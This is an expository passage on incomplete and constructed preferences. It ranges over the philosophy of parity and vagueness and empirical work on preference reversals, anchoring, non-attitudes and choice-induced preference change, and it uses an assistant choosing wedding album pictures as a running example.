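In the second wife example, suppose the woman cares about sparing her mother's feelings and about being kind to the second wife, and scores four possible albums from 0 to 10 on each. She has not decided how much each concern should count, but three weightings seem acceptable to her: 70% for her mother and 30% for the second wife, 50% for each, and 30% for her mother and 70% for the second wife. The numbers are invented.

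| Album | Mother | Second wife | 70/30 | 50/50 | 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her out | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Two group pictures | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Full-page portrait | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Blurred in a crowd | 7 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The group pictures rank above the blurred crowd under every weighting, even though the blurred crowd is slightly easier on the woman's mother, so she has settled that comparison. She is still undecided about whether to include the group pictures or leave the second wife out, because leaving her out ranks higher under the first weighting and the group pictures rank higher under the other two.

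The functions also apply to gambles. An even chance between leaving the second wife out and giving her a full-page portrait has expected scores of 5.15, 5.25 and 5.35, while the group pictures score 6 on every function. If the woman accepts the conditions of the theorem, she therefore prefers the group pictures to tossing a coin between the other two albums, even though she cannot rank the group pictures against either album alone.

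The equal weighting doesn't affect any of these rankings. Its scores are the average of the other two columns, so whenever the outer weightings agree, it must agree with them. The manuscript proves more generally that adding mixtures of the functions already in a set never changes the preference that the set represents. Every weighting between 70/30 and 30/70 is therefore admissible, whether or not we list it.

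A single score would hide how much the woman has left open. For example, the 50/50 column respects every preference she has settled, but it also ranks the group pictures above leaving the second wife out. Someone who sees only that column cannot tell which comparisons are hers. The manuscript makes the same criticism of earlier work by Robert Aumann, who looked for a single function consistent with an incomplete preference. Such a function exists, but we cannot recover the original preference from it.

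Wittgenstein's image in section 77 fits the set of functions well. He imagines trying to draw a sharp picture that corresponds to a blurred one. If the blurred picture contains a vague red rectangle, several sharp rectangles would correspond to it. But if the colours run together with no hint of an outline, a circle or a heart would correspond just as well as a rectangle. An indeterminate goal is normally like the vague rectangle. The woman's three weightings differ considerably, but none of them favours the blurred crowd.

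### The small-improvement argument

Someone might suspect that the woman is really indifferent between leaving the second wife out and including the group pictures. Philosophers test this suspicion with the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a career in corporate law and a career in philosophy, and its premises are as follows:

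1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical one.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By the second premise, the improved legal career would then be better than the philosophical one, which contradicts the third. So the original careers are not equally good, and since neither is better, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

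De Sousa stated the argument in terms of preference and indifference, and that version applies directly to the album. Suppose the printer offers slightly better paper, which raises both scores for the group pictures from 6 to 6.2. The woman prefers the improved version to the original, but leaving the second wife out still scores 6.9 under the first weighting, so her choice between that and the group pictures remains open. If she were indifferent, as someone might be between two nearly identical frames, the better paper would settle the choice.

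### Perhaps she merely does not know

The usual reply is that the first and third premises reflect only our ignorance. One career is better or the two are equal, but we cannot tell which. If this is right about preferences, the woman has a complete ranking that she cannot find, and her goal is tacit rather than indeterminate.

Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. You have tasted both, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You seem to know everything relevant, and you have authority on what tastes better to you. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades while you drink the tea, as he had found with whiskies. Chang responds by switching the example to two dresses hanging side by side.

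She also gives a version that does not depend on judging any particular pair. It uses a long row of legal careers, identical except that each pays slightly more than the one before. The first is clearly worse than the philosophical career and the final one is clearly better. She assumes that a single dollar cannot turn a worse career into a better one, so some legal career in the row must be neither better nor worse than the philosophical one. The two cannot be equal either. If they were, adding fifty cents to the legal salary would make that career better and taking away fifty cents would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would turn a worse career into a better one.

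Someone who blames ignorance can reject the assumption and insist that the legal career becomes better at some exact salary, although we will never find it. This is easier to accept about the value of careers, which might not depend on anyone's opinion, than about what a person prefers. If the woman has a hidden ranking of the albums, something about her must make it hers, such as the steady verdicts that mark a tacit goal. Some people will be disposed to give such verdicts without realising it, and experiments can look for this disposition. But if she would not judge the albums steadily, and none of her other attitudes favours one over the other, she has no hidden ranking to be ignorant of. The ignorance reply therefore works for some principals, but not as a general account of unsettled preferences.

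### Incomplete, incomparable, on a par or vague

The argument shows that a ranking has a gap, but not whether the incompleteness is, in Sen's terms, tentative or assertive. If it is tentative, the woman is still thinking about the weights and expects more thought to rule some of them out. If it is assertive, she has concluded that there is no right way to weigh her mother against the second wife, and she doesn't expect more thought to help. The functions don't distinguish these cases, and the table would look the same in both.

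Chang argues that in many gaps of this kind the two things are still comparable, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She supposes that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative and that neither is more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, leading from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If she is right, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

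The principle about small changes is the weak point, and *Parity and Comparability* objects to the step where Chang uses it. Chang herself accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one situation, and 9 and 10 in another. If we refuse to trade one person's well-being against the other's, we cannot compare the two situations. But if we raise the 9 in the second situation to 10, it becomes better than the first, since nobody is worse off, so one small change has made an incomparable pair comparable. Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where we can balance the relevant considerations against each other.

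The representation by several functions behaves like the exception. If the group pictures scored 6.8 on both concerns, the woman still could not rank them against leaving the second wife out, but at 7 they would rank higher under every weighting. The mathematics neither supports nor refutes parity, because a philosopher can describe the disagreement between the functions as either parity or incomparability.

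John Broome argues instead that the word "better" is vague. It can be indeterminate which of two careers is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thin hair is bald. According to *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), his main premise is the "collapsing principle". The principle is that, for any x and y, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y.

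Suppose that in the middle of the row of legal careers, it is simply false that either the legal or the philosophical career is better. Higher up the row, the legal career is clearly better. The edge between the two zones seems blurred, so there should be salaries where it is indeterminate whether the legal career is better but false that the philosophical one is. But the collapsing principle makes it true that the legal career is better at those salaries, which contradicts the indeterminacy. Broome concludes that a middle zone of definite incomparability cannot have blurred edges. Since the edges do seem blurred, the middle zone must be vague as well.

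The same 2004 paper calls the collapsing principle dubious. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also doubts that vagueness rules out incomparability, and builds a formal model that contains both. But the vagueness view does not need the principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the view without it, arguing that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about these cases. In a later paper, Chang agrees that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness.

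Chang's case against vagueness depends on how we may resolve borderline cases. Suppose that Jack has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald". When he comes to Herbert, a borderline case, he may toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree. Now suppose Jack has to say whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. Chang thinks that a coin toss would be out of place, and that if Jill gave the opposite answer, the two could argue about it. Different weightings of musical and sculptural achievement might give different answers, but people can also argue about which weighting to adopt.

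A defender of vagueness could reply that we can't arbitrarily stipulate where some vague words apply, particularly evaluative ones. Chang allows for this but thinks it would require a new account of vagueness. Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call these cases, and an assistant choosing wedding pictures can ignore most of it. The woman has no existing preference between the two albums for the assistant to uncover, whether they are incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked. Chang's observation about the coin matters more, because it suggests that a person with no settled preference may still have something to think about.

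### How deliberation settles an end

According to an old view, usually traced to Aristotle, people deliberate only about means. A doctor considers how to heal a patient, not whether to. Aurel Kolnai rejected this view in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that Aristotle's phrase was broader than "means" and also covered working out what would count as achieving the end. Someone who wants a restful holiday may have to decide what would make a holiday restful for her before she can work out how to get one.

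Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). He calls this specifying an end, though it need not involve writing anything down for a delegate. A person narrows an end by adding detail, so that satisfying the new version also satisfies the old one. She then judges the new version by how well it fits with her other ends.

Suppose the woman starts by thinking that the album should be fair to everyone. Overnight she narrows this to a rule that everyone who took part in the day should appear, but only the people who brought her up should have a portrait. When she tries the rule on particular people, the result is good for her grandmother but absurd for the caterers, so she changes "everyone who took part" to "every guest". The second wife was a guest but did not bring the woman up, so she appears in the group pictures and has no portrait.

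In the table, this kind of deliberation removes weightings. If the woman decides that her mother's feelings should not count for more than the second wife's, she rules out the 70/30 column and every weighting between it and 50/50. The group pictures are then better than leaving the second wife out under every remaining weighting, but the full-page portrait is not ruled out. If she also decides that the second wife's feelings should not count for more than her mother's, only equal weights are left, and the group pictures are the best option.

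The table makes this look tidier than it usually is. While she was thinking, the woman might have remembered that the second wife sewed the dress, and gratitude would then be a third concern with no column in the table. Hart describes something similar in the law of negligence. We want people to take reasonable care, but cannot say in advance what sacrifices this should involve. Stopping to look and listen at a crossing is almost no sacrifice, unless a man in the car is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. We have to decide how much that precaution is worth only when we meet such a case.

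### Is the settlement arbitrary?

An obvious objection is that if the woman's reasons support only one answer, her goal was settled all along and she only had to work it out. If they don't, the objection goes, the last step is no better than tossing a coin, whatever she says about fairness.

Hart writes that when someone extends a rule to a new case, the conclusion is "in effect a choice", but it need not be arbitrary or irrational. The person can defend the choice by pointing to relevant resemblances between the new case and the clear ones. Someone can therefore have reasons for an answer even if other answers are also acceptable.

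When the woman decides for a reason, she takes on commitments that she can later keep or break. Suppose she included the second wife because every guest should appear, and the assistant then asks about the second wife's son. She has the same reason to include him, and if she leaves him out, she will have to explain the difference or revise her view. If she had decided about his mother by tossing a coin, the result would give her no reason to include him or leave him out.

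The reply does not remove all the arbitrariness. Another woman with the same family and the same initial concerns might think just as carefully, decide that an album belongs to the people who brought her up, and leave the second wife out, without either woman having made a mistake. Testing the choice against her other ends may rule out some answers but still leave more than one. The first woman can defend her choice, but she cannot show that her original goal required it.

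Once she has chosen, she may think she had wanted this all along. Wittgenstein warns against that thought in section 76. He says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around the concept of a game, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one at all. The new concept would be akin to his own but not the same. Likewise, the woman's album of group pictures fits the goal she began with, but an album without the second wife would have fit it too.

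## Constructed preferences: formed by being asked

The woman spent a night deciding about her father's second wife. People answer most questions much faster, even questions about things they have never considered. They give conflicting answers to questions that ought to be equivalent, which is the main evidence that they often construct a preference while replying.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

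Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- **P bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **$ bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The P bet has the better probability of winning and the $ bet has the bigger prize. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost the same:

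- P bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- $ bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

A researcher can find out which bet someone prefers by asking her to choose one to play, or by asking for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet if she owned it. If both answers express the same preference, she will put the higher price on the bet she chose. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that many people would instead choose the P bet but put the higher price on the $ bet. Psychologists now call this pattern a preference reversal.

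In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, priced every bet on its own. They chose the P bet about half the time. When they had chosen the P bet, 73% of the students always put a higher price on the $ bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

No money changed hands in that experiment. The second experiment asked for the highest price people would pay for a bet. People usually offer less as buyers than they demand as sellers, so Lichtenstein and Slovic expected fewer inflated prices for the $ bets, and fewer reversals. In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change their minds. The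 percentages below come from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic reported.

| Experiment | People | Type of price | P-bet choices reversed | $-bet choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real money | 56% | 11% |

Careless mistakes are a poor explanation for these results. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it. Even when fitted as closely as possible to the data, the model predicted that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but they were far from equal in all three experiments. The students were not indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and their choices of the P bet averaged 3.10 when they later reversed them and 3.06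 when they did not.

The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of the 14 gamblers out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when he showed them how he could exploit them. To use invented prices, suppose a gambler values the $ bet at $10 and the P bet at $4, but would rather play the P bet. He sells her the $ bet for $10, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet from her for $4. She has lost $6 and has no bet, and he can repeat the trades. The other two gamblers understood this and still insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

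Reversals have replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to discredit the finding but confirmed it. In their first experiment, people reversed 56% of their P-bet choices when nothing was at stake and 70% when they played for money. Chu and Chu (1990) showed that reversals become less common when an experimenter actually exploits people. But a person can escape exploitation either by lowering her price or by changing her choice, so we cannot tell from her later consistency which of her first answers better reflected what she wanted.

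### Why the two answers conflict

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the prices by the anchoring and adjustment described earlier. A person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win, because it is already in dollars, and lowers it to allow for everything else. To reach the expected value, she must take 5 cents off the $4 prize of the P bet but just over $12 off the $16 prize of the $ bet. If she makes only half of each adjustment, she prices the P bet at about $3.98 and the $ bet at about $9.97. When she chooses between the bets, she can compare them feature by feature and has no obvious number to start from.

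The second experiment included 49 pairs of bets, enough to see what affected prices and choices. People were more likely to price the $ bet higher when its prize was larger relative to the P bet's (a correlation of .55), but this made no difference to their choices (−.03). The difference in possible losses had a strong effect on choices (.82) and none on prices.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) proposed a more general account, contingent weighting, in which the weight people give each attribute depends on the kind of response they are asked for. An attribute counts for more if it uses the same units as the answer, as prizes do when people name prices. When people choose, the attribute they consider most important counts for more, because it gives them an easy reason for their choice.

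One of their examples involved two road safety programmes. Programme X would leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million, while programme Y would leave 570 deaths and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% chose X. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of X, for example, implied that she would prefer Y if X cost $55 million. Only 4% of this group gave answers that implied a preference for X. Saving lives counted for much more when people had to pick a programme than when they had to match numbers.

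Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) obtained data that did not fit contingent weighting. They argue that the way of asking changes how people combine the attributes, but not the value they put on each one. Under some conditions, people seemed to rate a bet's attractiveness by adding the values of its probability and its prize, but to price it by multiplying them. In an invented example, someone values the probability and prize of one bet at 0.9 and 0.3, and those of another at 0.4 and 0.7. The first bet scores higher if she adds (1.2 to 1.1), but the second scores higher if she multiplies (0.28 to 0.27). So a person's preference can reverse without any change in her basic values.

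Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) also had people choose between the bets and fixed sums of money, and traced about two-thirds of the reversals to overpricing of the $ bet. In these cases, people typically named a high price for the $ bet but took a smaller sum when offered it instead of the bet.

A question can also affect the answer to a later one by bringing some considerations to mind. In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should let reporters from communist countries come in and send back the news as they saw it. Hyman and Sheatsley (1950) report that 37% said yes when this question came first, and 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether communist countries should admit American reporters. The earlier question had reminded people of fairness between countries. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, when attitudes had softened, and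 the share still rose from 55% to 75%.

Putting options side by side has a similar effect. In a study by Hsee and colleagues, one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately thought better of the first, presumably because it is hard to know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot. People who saw both preferred the second. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers similarly said that his view of the $ bet changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

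### Labile values and the person who asks

In a 1980 chapter, reprinted in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein discussed what such findings mean for anyone who asks people about their values. They use "labile" for values that change easily with the way someone asks about them. If someone does not know what she wants, a good part of her answer may come from how she is asked, though researchers had usually treated elicitation as a neutral tool for bringing out opinions people already hold.

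They divide an elicitor's influence into four kinds, all of which could occur in the wedding album example. The assistant can define the issue by asking whether the second wife should have a portrait and never mentioning group pictures. It can control the woman's perspective by asking just after she has spoken to her mother. It can raise her confidence in what she said by reading it back as a tidy list of principles. And it can change the woman herself by raising a consideration that she will keep thinking about for years.

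The resulting errors also differ. A confusing question adds random error, while a hint about the "correct" response pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. A question can make answers too extreme by suggesting that the respondent's opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are. The woman might say 85 if asked to score the importance of family harmony from 0 to 100. The assistant would then have a precise number for something she has hardly thought about, and might act when it should be cautious.

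Psychologists at first treated many of these influences as nuisances to remove from their experiments, and Fischhoff and colleagues describe how several later became research topics. But an elicitor cannot remove all of them, because any question about the second wife has to describe the options somehow and come before or after some other question.

### An arbitrary first price

Anchoring is the clearest case of a question supplying content for its answer, because the researcher can choose a number that has nothing to do with the subject. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The number influenced people's estimates even though they had seen it come from the wheel.

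In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products worth about $70 on average, without mentioning the market prices. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for the dollar amount given by the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

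The table compares the average prices of the students with the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of numbers.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students with high numbers offered two to three times as much. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They seemed to know which product was better without knowing what either was worth to them. (Whether they had no price in mind or could not retrieve one is a further question.)

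Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student whose number ends in 25 might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine, and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. Her range does not determine whether she should buy the average wine for $25. If she says yes for whatever reason, she has to say yes to the rare wine at $25 as well, and the prices she names later should both be at least $25, with a higher price for the rare wine.

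At first, many cut-offs fit what she has decided, as with the linen cover. Saying yes to $25 rules out the lower ones. She reasons correctly after that, but she starts from an answer that her original goal did not require.

The students might have treated the number as a hint about market value, so in later experiments Ariely and colleagues used something with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. People heard the sound before they named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again, so they knew what they were pricing. In one experiment with 132 people, some first considered an offer of 10 cents and others an offer of 50 cents. The first group then asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. Both groups priced sounds of different lengths nine times, and the gap did not close.

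The order of the sounds also affected the prices. When the sounds lasted minutes rather than seconds, people who started with the shortest asked for $3.78 for 100 seconds and, by the end, $7.15 for 600 seconds. Those who started with the longest asked for $5.16 for 600 seconds and, by the end, $2.01 for 100 seconds. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, but their first prices were fairly close even though one sound was six times as long as the other. Each group then adjusted from its own first price.

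The first offer continued to influence people's prices even when later offers were at the opposite extreme. Another group of 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds, each with its own hypothetical offer. Half were offered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the rest were offered 90, 50 and then 10. If people simply followed the latest offer, those whose offers rose would have asked for more to hear the final sound. They asked for less, an average of 45 cents compared with 63 for the others.

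### Orderly answers with an arbitrary origin

Coherent arbitrariness is a problem for anyone who uses consistency to check whether an answer is genuine. Economists often test whether people buy less when prices rise and whether their choices are transitive. Someone who remembers her earlier answers and tries to stay consistent with them can pass both tests, whatever her first answer was. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even consumers who chose at random from what they could afford would tend to buy less of whatever became more expensive.

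If the woman says £80 for the linen cover, she might offer £40 for a matching box that she thinks is worth half as much. If she had said £25, she would have offered £12.50. Either pair of answers looks reasonable, and her later answers about a slipcase or guest book would fit whichever pair she had given. Someone would have to compare her with people who started from a different number to see the effect of the opening one.

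Markets do not necessarily reveal this arbitrariness either. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which people in small groups bid the payment they would accept to hear the scream. People who had first considered 10 cents bid an average of 67 cents for the longest sound, while those who had first considered a dollar bid $2.11. Bids within each group became more alike, but the level they moved towards depended on the amount its members had first considered.

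Even a strong anchor had no detectable effect on many comparisons. In the experiment with the longer sounds, people ranked the scream against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering they had bought spoiled milk. Their social security numbers had changed how much money they wanted but made no detectable difference to the ranking. In another experiment, people chose between the sound and having a finger squeezed in a vice, and the opening offers again had no significant effect. The arbitrary part seems to have been how people converted the noise into an amount of money.

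Other exchange rates can be arbitrary too. Ariely and colleagues asked people to trade the sound against drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who first considered one minute of sound would tolerate 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who first considered three minutes would tolerate 162 seconds. Both groups would tolerate more of the sound to avoid a larger drink.

In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers asked whether people even know if an experience is pleasant. Students who were asked whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading went on to treat it as worth paying for, while those asked whether they would attend if paid treated it as a chore. In both groups, the amount students would pay or want to be paid increased with the length of the reading.

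Anchoring results have replicated much less well than preference reversals. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who repeated the experiment and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the scream experiment and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. In another large experiment, people considered selling a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, which had no reliable effect on how much they asked for it.

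Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, contrast these inconsistent results with the robust effects of anchors on factual estimates. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate average effect on prices, with large differences between studies, so we shouldn't expect an arbitrary number to triple what people will pay. The explanation of anchoring is also in doubt. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move steadily away from an anchor and stop too soon, and recommends discarding the current version of that theory. Consistent answers can still have an arbitrary origin, but these findings make the size of the problem for ordinary prices much less certain.

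### Answers with no view behind them

Someone who constructs a price will use it again, but other people answer a question without forming any view. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes, and his evidence came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

Converse (1964) reported that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side on a typical policy question in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers to it predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have made the prediction worse. Converse concluded that a minority had stable opinions on this question and that the others answered more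 or less at random. As a rough illustration, 6 people with fixed views and 14 tossing coins would produce 13 matching answers out of 20 on average.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability. Someone may have a definite view about public housing but none about power stations, and answer according to whichever comes to mind. When Achen corrected for this kind of measurement error, the underlying attitudes looked much more stable. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) likewise found much greater stability when they averaged each person's answers to several questions on a topic.

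But averaging can hide that people have no view on the particular policies. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) re-examined decades of American and British surveys and attributed most of the instability to the opinions themselves. They estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Most people with stable views know which positions go together politically and agree with their party.

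Researchers have also asked people about things that do not exist, so nobody could have had a prior view. In 1980, Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they interviewed in Cincinnati gave an opinion on repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had invented. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

Even these answers are not always random. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, treats them as attempts to make sense of an ambiguous question, since people normally assume that whatever an interviewer mentions is relevant. In a 1991 study, he and two colleagues asked German students about an unexplained "educational contribution". Students were more favourable if they had just answered a question about Swedish student grants than if they had just answered one about American tuition fees. They had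 apparently worked out what the contribution might be and then judged that. Their answers were closer to constructed preferences than to random answers, although the students had supplied the policy they were judging.

The difference would affect what the assistant should do with the woman's answers. If she picks matt paper over gloss only because it came first in the list, the assistant has learned nothing about her, and recording the answer as a preference could rule out pictures that look better on gloss. The same can happen when people rate responses to train an AI system.

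### Questions that change what people do

A question can also affect what people do days later. In an experiment by Steven Sherman (1980), a caller asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society if someone asked them to. Almost half said yes. When a different caller made the request a few days later, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. People overestimated how likely they were to agree, but making the prediction seems to have made them more likely to do so.

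Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, and it has also appeared in consumer research. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) used data from a survey of more than 40,000 American households and found that asking people whether they intended to buy a car raised the share who bought one in the next six months from 2.4% to 3.3%.

The average effect is much smaller than Sherman's experiment might suggest. In a meta-analysis of 116 published tests, Wood and colleagues (2016) estimated it at 0.24 standard deviations. Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) considered only randomised trials on health behaviour and estimated it at 0.09, with signs that journals had favoured positive results. Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003) also failed to replicate an early finding that asking people whether they will vote greatly increases turnout.

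These studies do not show that the question created a new preference. It might have reminded someone who already wanted to help the charity, or led a family that would have bought a car next year to buy it sooner. If the assistant asks the woman whether she plans to send her aunts copies of the album, she may become more likely to send them, whether or not she had thought of it before.

### Choices that change later preferences

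Choosing something may also make a person like it more. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as toasters and coffee makers, then let them choose one of two to take home. When they rated everything again, they usually rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Brehm proposed that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they gave up, and reduce the discomfort by changing how they see the options.

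Dozens of later studies used the same design, but Chen and Risen (2010) showed that the design can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the woman's true liking for two portraits is 7 and 5 out of 10, but in a hurry she rates both at 6. She then chooses the one she really likes better, which reveals a preference that her ratings missed. When she rates them again more carefully, she gives them 7 and 5. The gap between her ratings has grown by two points, but her liking for the portraits hasn't changed.

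To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice before choosing. Ratings still rose for the items people later chose and fell for those they later rejected, although the choice could not have caused a change that came before it. Researchers now use this order as a control, and count only the extra change when the choice comes between the ratings.

Another solution is to use a choice that cannot reveal an existing preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told people they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too quickly to see consciously. In fact, the screen showed meaningless symbols, and people learned which destination they had "chosen" only afterwards. They later rated it higher than before. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings did not change.

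Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the problem Chen and Risen had identified, and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choices therefore do seem to change preferences, though by less than the older studies implied. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) still detected the change two and a half to three years later.

So when the woman chooses two group pictures on Friday, she may come to like them more because she chose them. If the assistant asks again a month later, she might truthfully report a firm preference for those pictures that she did not have when it first asked.

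## Was anything settled before the question?

People's answers change with the wording of a question, its place in a list, an arbitrary number or an earlier choice. Many psychologists conclude that people often have no preference to report until somebody asks for one. Simon and colleagues (2008) repeat a well-known way of putting this, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology. The reasoning behind the comparison goes roughly like this:

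1. If a person has a settled preference between two options, she will give the same answer under any equivalent procedure.
2. Equivalent procedures produce different answers.
3. So she had no settled preference between the options.

Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures put the options in different orders. His more modest result is that no utility function can represent preferences unless they are stable across equivalent procedures and equivalent descriptions of the options. This is hard to dispute, but it concerns a person's answers as a whole, and she may have had a clear preference before she gave any of them.

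What changing answers show depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat a preference as a pattern in someone's choices. On that view, changing answers show that the pattern is missing, but they reveal nothing about the person's state of mind. Rubinstein and Salant, writing on revealed preference, list mental preferences among the basic concepts of economic theory. These are attitudes towards objects, and a person can have one even when there is nothing to choose, as when she prefers one season to another. If the woman's preferences are attitudes of this kind, the argument works only if she expresses them reliably.

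### Settled preferences that come out wrong

An inaccurate answer doesn't show that a person had no settled value before the question. Bathroom scales may show two kilos less on carpet than on tiles, but the person standing on them still has a weight. Similarly, the woman who said £40 for the linen cover had already settled on £50. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's finding that overpricing accounts for most preference reversals fits this explanation. A gambler may have preferred the P bet all along, chosen it, and then named too high a price for the $ bet.

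But the finding also fits a gambler who improvised both answers. To call one answer a distortion, we need some sign that the other reflects a preference she already had. For example, she might correct her price as soon as she sees it beside her choice. Several of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers changed an answer after a little persuasion. The two who stood by both answers are harder to explain. If no procedure brings out a hidden preference and they would reject any correction, then no fact about them makes such a preference theirs.

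### Questions that carry different information

Two procedures are equivalent if any settled preference would imply matching answers to both. Procedures that seem equivalent can still give people different information. If the printer's price list runs from £20 to £400, the woman learns something about what covers cost by reading it, and she could sensibly change her limit.

Carlson and Bond (2006) reduced the effects of context on choices by showing people the possible levels of each attribute beforehand. In one of their studies, people listed the levels themselves, with similar results. This suggests that missing information is only part of the problem, because people who write their own lists learn nothing from outside. They must already have had knowledge that they would otherwise have failed to use.

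The same might be true of values. In the poll about communist reporters, suppose someone already believed that both countries should follow the same rule, but thought of it only when the earlier question reminded her. Her answer would depend on the order of the questions, even though her commitments had already settled the matter. Someone else might care about both fairness and security without having decided which matters more, and the order might determine which one guided her answer. We can't tell these two people apart from the poll's percentages.

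### Failure on some comparisons

As many as 64% of people in the poll might also have given the same answer in either order. The share who said yes differed by 36 percentage points, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, the order changed the answers of at least 36% of people.

Researchers also tend to choose comparisons where they expect an effect. Lichtenstein and Slovic closely matched the expected values of their bets, and nobody would expect many reversals if the alternative to the P bet were a 1% chance of winning a dollar. In the anchoring experiments, people who gave very different prices for the same wine still agreed about which wine was better. An unstable answer about one comparison is therefore weak evidence about the others.

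A narrower version of the argument survives these objections. If the woman has the same information and considerations in mind each time, gives different answers to equivalent questions, and sees no reason to call either answer a mistake, she probably had no settled preference on that comparison. Few of the classic experiments tested all of these conditions for each person.

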